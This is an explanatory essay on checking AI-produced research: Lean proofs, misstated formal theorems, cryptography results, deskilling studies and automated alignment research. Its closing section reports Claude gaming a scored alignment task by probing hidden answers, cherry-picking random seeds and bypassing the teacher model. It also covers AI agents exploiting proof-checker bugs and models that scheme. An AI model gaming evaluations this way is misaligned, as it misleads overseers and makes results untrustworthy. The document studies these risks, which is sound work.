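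Lean has three standard axioms, which it accepts without proof as starting points. Roughly, they let one treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat equivalent objects as equal. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

In *We have proof automation now* (2026), the programmer Adam Langley points out that once a statement is correct, in theory only the existence of its proof matters. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and no matter how many attempts failed first. Readers therefore don't need to trust the author, just as someone who multiplies 83 by 97 to check a factorization doesn't need to trust whoever found it.

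People still need to treat the files with caution, because Lean is also a programming language and a proof can contain code that interferes with the checking. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a page in Lean's manual, classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. For the Riemann hypothesis, people therefore exported the proof to a data file that could not run code, and checked that file.

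### Who checked the Riemann hypothesis, and how

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the certification. Human experts review Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Rubinstein and Sutherland published details of their own checks, Rubinstein's at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Sutherland's at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

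| Possible fault | How people checked for it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't express the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| The proof uses altered definitions | Sutherland confirmed that 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, and two programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof assumes something extra | Rubinstein and Sutherland listed its axioms and found only the three standard ones |
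| The kernel accepts an invalid step | Several independently written checkers examined the proof |

Dozens of people also compiled the code, confirming that the files formed a complete proof. Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped write. The verdicts came from the checking programs, so no one relied on Claude to judge the proof, and Rubinstein and Sutherland published what others needed to repeat the checks.

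The communities announced their "full confidence" before the official comparison tool had finished its run. Maier reports that parts of it were still running on 22 November, and that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard was waiting for the result. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of about 76,000 lines. Its theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to examine them again. Rubinstein reports that this version passed the official comparison, and that all six kernels used in that run accepted it.

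### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether a statement expresses what its author meant. In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, $s$ is a complex number and $\zeta$ is the zeta function. The statement says that for every $s$,

$$\text{if }\zeta(s)=0,\ s\ne-2(n+1)\text{ for every natural number }n,\text{ and }s\ne1,\text{ then }\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

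The first exclusion removes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0. If they started at 1, the formula would fail to exclude −2 and the statement would be false. The second exclusion is there because the zeta function has no value at 1. Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, so Mathlib has to assign one. The condition $s\ne1$ makes that value irrelevant.

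The same requirement explains two conventions that can surprise a mathematician. For natural numbers, Lean defines $3-5$ as 0, because $-2$ is not a natural number. It also defines $1/0$ as 0. These conventions can change the meaning of a statement, but they don't allow false proofs. For instance, the rule that $(a-b)+b=a$ for natural numbers requires $b$ to be no larger than $a$, and anyone who uses the rule must prove this.

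Suppose someone wants to know whether $\sqrt2$ is a fraction. It is a fraction if there are positive whole numbers $x$ and $y$ with $x^2=2y^2$, and the ancient Greeks proved that there are none. Now suppose that the person asks an AI system to prove, in Lean, that some positive natural numbers satisfy

$$x^2-2y^2=0$$

The system can choose $x=y=1$. Lean then evaluates $x^2-2y^2=1-2$ as 0, and the kernel accepts the proof. Someone who read only the headline would think that a computer had overturned a famous theorem. Writing $x^2=2y^2$ would avoid the subtraction and restore the intended meaning. Division causes similar trouble. Lean evaluates $1/0$ as 0, so it accepts a proof that some real number satisfies $1/x=0$.

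A misstatement can also make a true theorem false. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena Project blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n\ge3$. This version is false because $a$, $b$ and $c$ can all be 0. An AI system asked to prove or disprove it could produce a valid disproof.

In documented cases with AI-written proofs, the formal theorem is often narrower than the claim beside it. The Xena Project reports that, of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean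 code could still assume it does. That would be automation bias, even though the kernel checked the code correctly.

The mismatch also appeared on a smaller scale when the website Artificial Wasteland examined 26 of its own Lean files after reading the Xena Project post. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but that 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

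### When the definitions are long

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because its statement takes one line and Mathlib already had the definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that formalised them and also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. That proof tested the definitions, since a badly wrong one would probably have blocked it. The statement was also public before the AI proof existed, so nobody had written it to suit the proof.

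Other statements need far more reading. According to the Xena Project, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The definitions that give this theorem its meaning take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and he considered the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

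That evidence is good for a classification, because if one group had the wrong definition, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem unprovable. It would be poor evidence for a statement like the one about $\sqrt2$, where the mistake made the proof easier. A reviewer can look for such mistakes by proving simple known facts about each definition and trying small or extreme values in the statement.

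### Whether the kernel is sound

Like any program, a kernel can have bugs. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs in August. A system that found a kernel bug could in principle use it to "prove" a false theorem. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being explicitly asked.

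Independent checkers reduce the risk, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also supervised Claude in writing a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard assumptions about set theory are consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. A bug in the compiler could also undermine con-leche, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another programming language, with a proof that the translation follows the same method.

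The remaining assumption is that Lean's rules are consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the rules are consistent exactly when ordinary set theory, plus an assumption that infinitely many very large infinite sets exist, is consistent. Few mathematicians would worry more about an inconsistency there than about an error in a 100-page human proof.

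People still had to interpret the programs' output. Sutherland reports that older versions of con-leche and its translation declined the Riemann proof, rather than rejecting it, because they did not support one construction in it. A newer con-leche accepted the proof in just over three minutes. Very long proofs also cause practical problems. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. De Moura writes that one project exceeds 50 million lines, and that current methods for running outside checkers don't scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that some people propose.

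### What a correct theorem meant for encryption

Even a correct proof of the intended statement may not settle what the result means in practice. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with Lean proofs and results that Claude had found. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers use hard problems about them to protect data against future quantum computers. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Most web browsers already support ML-KEM.

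The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of these structured problems much faster than expected. A messaging app user would want to know whether anyone could now read their messages. The theorem does not settle this because it is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the amount of computation grows as the problem gets larger.

Suppose an old attack takes $2^n$ steps on a problem of size $n$, and a new one takes $n^{10\log_2 n}$ steps.

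| Size $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{256}$ steps | $2^{640}$ steps |
| 1,024 | $2^{1024}$ steps | $2^{1000}$ steps |
| 4,096 | $2^{4096}$ steps | $2^{1440}$ steps |

The new attack is far better for large problems but far worse at $n=256$. A proof assistant could verify its growth rate without showing whether it threatened a system in use.

Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) points out that both standards keep $n$ at 256 and increase security by adding more components. The proved speed-up applies when $n$ grows. The panel estimated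 that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards.

The panel used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate the resources it would need. An error in the estimate would matter little, because the attack would be impossible to carry out even if the estimate were wrong by an enormous factor.

The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether this would make the standards easier to break. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because future quantum computers could break the older systems far more easily. It also advised new users to choose the highest security level they could, and urged standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised existing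 users to do nothing for now, since a hurried change could introduce a mistake more dangerous than the attack. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its standards.

These recommendations depend on costs, deadlines and guesses about future research, none of which appear in the theorem. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but it still rated both standards among the strongest available. In another announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published the details, so outside cryptographers cannot check those findings in the same way.

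### Research that can and cannot be formalised

Proof assistants work best where a conclusion follows from definitions alone. This covers most of mathematics and theoretical computer science, along with software whose required behaviour someone can state precisely. Most software used to take too much work to verify. Langley cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Language models can now write many such proofs.

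A statement proved about software can also be true but incomplete. Suppose a company wants a program that compresses files, and asks for a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies this statement, so someone has to notice that the statement doesn't require compressed files to be smaller. Likewise, a proof could have shown that Nguyen's cosmology program calculated a particular formula, but a physicist would still have had to supply the right formula.

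Lean can't check whether a formula describes the world. It could confirm that Schwartz's C-parameter never exceeds 3/4 when all the particles lie in one plane, but not that real collisions behave as his theory predicts. In a medical trial, it could check a statistical derivation but not whether the patients took the drug. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or worth having.

Researchers disagree about how quickly to formalise mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, which they think would probably do lasting damage. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalisations, warns that people still need to check whether its statements match the original papers.

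### A theorem nobody can explain

According to Maier, as of 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can still use the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis and no longer need that condition. Volunteers have already combined the Lean proof with an earlier formalisation to prove Robin's inequality.

A mathematician who understands a proof can see which assumptions it really needs, where it would fail on a related problem, and which of its ideas might work elsewhere. People who accept the result without that understanding can do less with the method, and would struggle to redirect an AI system that got stuck while trying to extend the result. Yuen had a similar complaint about OpenAI's proof in quantum computing.

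Formalisation can also help people understand a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had "some small lingering doubts" about a difficult proof he had written, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant in "navigating through the thick jungle". But he knew what his argument was meant to do before anyone formalised it, whereas readers of the Riemann proof have to work out its ideas from the code.

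The 76,000-line version makes that more feasible. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take a little over five working weeks, though following the argument would take much longer. Sernau's team also posted an edition meant to be readable, which is about four times as long.

Rubinstein has started a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. His draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to 13 further claims and doesn't fully prove any of them. The kernel has not checked the guide's prose, so an explanation could be wrong even though the theorem is right. Mathematicians will have to read the guide to referee it.

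## Whether working with AI builds or erodes the ability to check it

Mathematicians who referee an explanation of the Riemann proof will draw on knowledge they gained by proving theorems themselves. Schwartz knew which logarithm to question because he had done similar calculations for decades. People who learn a subject while AI does much of the work may never gain that knowledge, and experts who stop practising may lose some of it. But learners can ask an AI system to explain whatever they don't understand, so working with AI could either build or erode the ability to check it.

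### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial with 52 programmers, nearly all of whom had at least four years' experience. They had to use Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and retrieving records and dealing with any that were missing. Everyone had written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write a complete solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

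The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. AI did not save significant time on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could find an error in code and explain it. This result matters most for oversight, because a supervisor who lets an AI system write the code still has to find and diagnose its mistakes.

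Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI got better at debugging because they made more mistakes. They ran into a median of three errors each, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a command that pauses a Trio program needs the word "await" in front of it, or the pause never happens and the timer prints all its seconds at once. People learn to look for this mistake by fixing it, so someone whose assistant always supplied the word may not notice when it is missing.

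The trial's registered plan did not include the comparison between question types, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall difference. The quiz also didn't measure how often people would reject faulty programs or correct ones.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
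|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts throughout averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The groups are also small, and the score of 86% comes from two people.

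Other trials point the same way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In Contractor and Reyes's supervised study of 211 people, however, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly used the assistant to explain concepts. These breakdowns also compare people who chose their own approach. Testing whether asking for explanations causes the better scores would require randomly assigning people to do it.

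Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026), objected that Shen and Tamkin had measured how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. The objection is fair, but researchers often have to learn new methods, and an AI system may choose one that its supervisor has never used. The trial lasted about an hour, and no participant's job depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from newer coding agents, which need even less human participation, but did not test any.

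### Doctors who already had the skill

Established experts have less to learn but could still get out of practice. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A doctor who can find adenomas unaided can also catch those the system fails to mark.

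Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors then used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

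The study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, and its own centres became busier during that period. After Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, they took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long each examination took, so they could not check whether busier doctors had rushed.

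Lost skill may not be the whole explanation. On the days when the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. The difference could be due to chance. But if the patients or the pace of work had changed, both later rates would have fallen, whether or not the doctors had lost any skill. Sánchez, whose review found no other direct evidence of lost clinical skill, calls the result an early signal.

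A newer trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
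|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. The data for the experienced doctors are compatible with a modest decline, but hardly with one as large as the Polish estimate. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the evidence for that group is weaker.

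Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors were paying less attention but had not forgotten what an adenoma looks like. This would be reassuring for a doctor who goes back to working without AI, but less so for a researcher who always works with it.

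Training with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later, independent colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

### What people do when they check

Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, is based on interviews by an AI interviewer with 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses. Of these, 51% described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test, another person or another AI system. Sixty-two people named an obstacle to checking. The most common was not knowing enough about the subject, though the researchers had expected it to be lack of time.

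These people were mostly frequent users who wanted to get better at using AI, and they chose which stories to tell, so the 51% probably overstates how often most people check answers against an outside source. In a survey that accompanied the interviews, they were less confident about judging whether an answer was complete than whether it was correct. That seems sensible, because a reader can look up a stated claim but has to know the subject to notice a missing one.

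The evidence from watching people work is less encouraging. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) asked 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, to think aloud while exploring the literature with AI tools. All 15 used signs of credibility such as a familiar author, the journal or the number of citations. Eight repeatedly checked names, dates and references by hand, and ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks.

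A familiar author's name is weak evidence that an AI-written summary is correct. In First Proof, ChatGPT attributed a theorem it had invented to a real paper. One of the 15 researchers described a similar problem, a citation that was probably real but unrelated to the topic. Another judged a plot by comparing its error bars and number of data points with those from earlier projects, which is a better check because it tests the evidence itself.

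A required check can also become a formality. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a system for writing literature reviews that pauses at several points until the user approves its work. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 of 63 participants said they had high or very high trust in its summaries and reports without further human checking. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust it more. The study recorded only what participants said, and none of them completed a full review. Even so, a log of approvals from such a system would be poor evidence that anyone had read the work.

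### The parts of the skill

These studies and the earlier cases suggest that skilled checking has at least four parts. Researchers have tested only some of them, and mostly on tasks other than research.

| Part of the skill | Example | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Forming an expectation before reading | Estimating the size of a result before seeing the model's figure | Tested on other tasks |
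| Knowing typical failures | Looking up a theorem that does most of a proof's work | Tested on predicting errors, with mixed results |
| Choosing a decisive test | Trying a case where the right and wrong formulas differ | Recommended, with indirect support |
| Matching effort to the stakes | Rederiving a formula on which three papers depend | Recommended only |

Islam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance on AI advice. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them commit to their own first.

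An expectation does not guarantee that someone will spot an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They also rarely changed their own ratings, so an expert could miss a wrong AI rating and still keep their own.

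*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether people can learn a model's typical failures. After the teaching, participants predicted the model's mistakes better in ten subjects and worse in four. Predicting where a model will fail helps people decide what to check, but it is different from finding the mistake. What they learn about one model may also not apply to the next.

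The case for decisive tests rests mainly on examples, such as the checks that Schwartz named and Claude carried out. The experiment by Irons and colleagues gives some support, because people caught more wrong answers with passages from the source than with a model's explanation. But the researchers supplied those passages, so participants didn't have to work out what to look at, which is the hard part in research.

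Matching effort to the stakes is partly arithmetic. Suppose an output has probability $p$ of being wrong, a check would catch a share $d$ of errors, and an error that gets through would cost $L$ hours of later work. On average the check saves

$$p\,d\,L$$

hours, so it is worth doing if it takes less time than that. With $p=0.02$, $d=0.5$ and $L=200$, it is worth up to two hours. If the error would cost only ten hours, it is worth six minutes. The difficulty is that a reviewer seldom knows any of these numbers, and someone new to a field may badly underestimate $L$ because they don't know which later results depend on the claim.

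### Whether people can learn to check

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University that teaches much of this. Students learn to verify every reference that a general chatbot produces from memory, but only a quarter of the details that a specialised tool extracts from papers, because such tools make fewer mistakes. They must also be able to defend every claim they submit, regardless of who or what wrote it.

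After the course, students were much more confident that they could detect fabricated information, an increase of 1.45 standard deviations. Gogovi did not report whether they detected more of it, and the study had no comparison group. The tumour-cell study showed that confidence is a poor substitute for testing detection directly.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who had attended a workshop with others who had not. In a science task, the students accepted or replaced suggested prompts, then judged the AI's answers. After accepting a vague prompt, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Both groups judged answers more accurately when the prompt was clear, and the difference was larger for the workshop group. The paper interprets this larger difference as better judgement, but it doesn't by itself show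 that the workshop group rejected more of the wrong answers.

No trial appears to have trained researchers to check AI-generated research and then measured their detection and false alarm rates. Experimenters could run one by training half of a group of reviewers, then giving everyone papers or proofs with planted errors, including kinds that the training had not covered. Repeating the test some months later, with output from a newer model, would show whether the skill lasted.

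Planted errors might also be good training. The programmers without AI learned from mistakes that showed up within seconds, whereas a referee who approves a false proof may not find out for years, if ever. Feedback seems to change habits. Anthropic's interviews included 18 substantial accounts of missing one of Claude's errors, and half of the people who gave them had since changed how they worked. Some now make Claude quote its source before it gives a recommendation. It is unknown whether they miss fewer errors as a result.

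### Whether future reviewers will know enough

Pessimists argue that people learn to judge work by doing it, and that AI is taking over the work beginners learn from. A professor who can use Claude to do a second-year student's calculation in two weeks has less reason to spend a year or two supervising the student. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) describes a similar disruption in Google Summer of Code, which brings newcomers into open-source software, and argues that mentors now matter more.

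If this happens in research, it will be hard to see at first. A field might have 900 people who can referee its hardest papers, each of whom does so for 30 years, so 30 leave and 30 join each year. If only 15 join each year, the field will still have 750 referees after ten years, but only 450 after thirty. Reviews done today would show no sign of the problem, and fixing it would take as long as training a specialist.

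The optimistic argument is that judging will become the skill people learn. Shen and Tamkin point out that accounting software let accountants spend their time on better bookkeeping and tax strategies instead of raw calculations, while they remained responsible for errors. A commentator quoted by The Hospitalist said that machines have taken over thousands of small skills and that society has mostly benefited, but that there had never been "a machine that can de-skill our attention, our creativity, and our reason".

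The comparison with accounting is weakest on reliability. Accountants can stop adding up columns because the software almost never gets the sum wrong. An AI system's mistakes in research are harder to predict, and finding them takes much of the knowledge needed to do the work. If AI systems became as reliable as accounting software, losing the ability to check them would matter much less, but people would still need a way to know that they had become that reliable.

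The two sides disagree mainly about whether someone can become a good judge of research without having done much of it. The results for programmers who asked only about concepts suggest that people can get a lot of help and still learn, but those programmers wrote the code and fixed the errors themselves. Studies of today's researchers can't settle the question either. Gautam and Choi note that many of their participants learned to do research before AI tools were widely available and used those earlier skills to check the output. The first researchers to train with these tools throughout are only now starting their careers.

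## Alignment research done by AI, where no answer key exists

AI companies want AI systems to take over much of alignment research, which aims to make such systems behave as intended. Few people can do this work, and they are slow compared with AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that if AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable while safety research still has to wait for people, there may be too little time to make the new models safe.

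*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how the plan might work. Researchers start with a model they are confident is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The model helps them gather evidence about its more capable successor. If the evidence looks good enough, they deploy the successor, which then helps assess the next model. People do less of the research each time, but they still have to decide whether to believe the results.

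Developers could be wrong about a model's safety for a long time without noticing. If a model answers honestly in all of 10,000 test conversations, its developers can be 95% confident that it would be dishonest less than 0.03% of the time in similar work. But those conversations are weak evidence about how it would behave if they let it run the company's servers, where lying could benefit it for the first time. A mistaken safety argument based on the conversations would look as good as a correct one, and there might be no failures to reveal the mistake while the model had only minor jobs.

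Scientists usually recover from mistakes like this. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then relativity changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers who relied on the same process might discover their mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. Carlsmith notes that a mistake in capabilities research, by contrast, may just mean a failed training run and another attempt.

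### Whether people can judge work they could not do

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people could supervise this research because evaluating it is easier than producing it. He proposed building a system just good enough to help people make faster progress on alignment. People would spend their time evaluating its work and discard anything they could not evaluate rigorously.

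Leike's examples from outside mathematics include shoppers comparing phones they couldn't build and managers assessing employees without redoing their work. He estimates that a paper for the NeurIPS conference takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Separate committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't show that either committee was right.

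His better argument is that if he were wrong, and evaluating alignment research were no easier than producing it, someone who solved alignment would struggle to convince anyone else to use the solution. Research done entirely by people would then be in trouble too.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) thinks the people in charge would probably know too little to benefit from outsourcing it. He compares them to the client in a satirical video who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. No more than two lines on a flat sheet of paper can all be perpendicular to one another, but the client doesn't know enough geometry to see the problem, so an expert who wants to be paid could hand over something that merely looks right.

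Finding a better expert doesn't solve this, because recognising one takes some expertise. Wentworth thinks training an AI system has the same problem. People who can't tell expert alignment research from confident nonsense can't reliably reward the expert research. They also may not realise they have failed, so they can't improve the system by fixing whatever goes wrong.

In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A colleague examines the model's internal activity and finds no attempt to deceive, only a prediction of the text that usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer. The colleague's finding is correct, but a model that only predicts typical text has not assessed the plan. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

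A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so people could still gain something by moving one step at a time and thinking hard about each proposal. The commenter concedes that training an AI system to explain its ideas clearly might not be enough. It would be hard to test whether that training still worked on alignment research, because the testers would themselves lack the expertise.

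Leike and Wentworth can both be right. Leike compares the difficulty of checking with the difficulty of producing, while Wentworth asks whether the checkers know enough to check at all. In First Proof, a specialist could see that one of ChatGPT's missing lemmas would be extremely hard to prove. Seeing this took far less work than proving it would, but someone outside the field could not have seen it. Wentworth recommends that people learn more about alignment, since even partial knowledge makes them more likely to notice an error, and this would help Leike's plan too.

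The checker's advantage may also be small. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* illustrates this objection with a 2021 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how abruptly AI would become powerful. People who followed it were confused about who was right. Readers could likewise find an AI system's arguments reasonable but be unable to tell whether those arguments were correct.

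### Empirical and conceptual research

Much alignment research is easier to judge than that debate was. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | See whether the number improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics | Finding out whether a type of training removes cheating or only hides it |
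| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether a set of experiments justifies trusting a more capable model |

Research can take a great deal of thought without being conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. He doesn't count relativity, though it was a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions. He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that experiments can test, since scientists have a good record of evaluating such work. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people in fields such as philosophy and forecasting have a weaker record and often fail to resolve their disagreements.

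Carlsmith proposes having AI systems do a lot of empirical research first, partly to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help readers find them.

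Because these experiments would have ground truth, they could show that a method works on string theory or philosophy. Someone would still have to judge whether it also works on arguments about the safety of a new model. Carlsmith accepts that making such an argument is partly conceptual, because it combines many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues add that even apparently simple experiments require many judgements. An AI system that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the tests and how to interpret what the model does.

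### Claude as an alignment researcher

In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude on alignment problems where a program could score the results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. A small language model, the teacher, labels training examples and gets some of them wrong. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is to make the student as good as it would have been with correct labels. The score is called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

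$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy with correct labels}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reached 75% would score 0.75.

In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

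The comparison favours Claude somewhat. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in 112 hours, a seventh of Claude's total. They were also adjusting old methods, while Claude could invent new ones. Claude could also submit unlimited attempts to the program that scored them against the hidden answers.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that Claude used its scored attempts to cheat. Claude could work out a hidden answer by changing its prediction for one example and seeing which choice scored higher. It also trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random settings, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next. On a task about judging whether programs were correct, it ran the programs and ignored the teacher model. On a mathematics task, it noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually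 right. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, but they detected and disqualified the entries.

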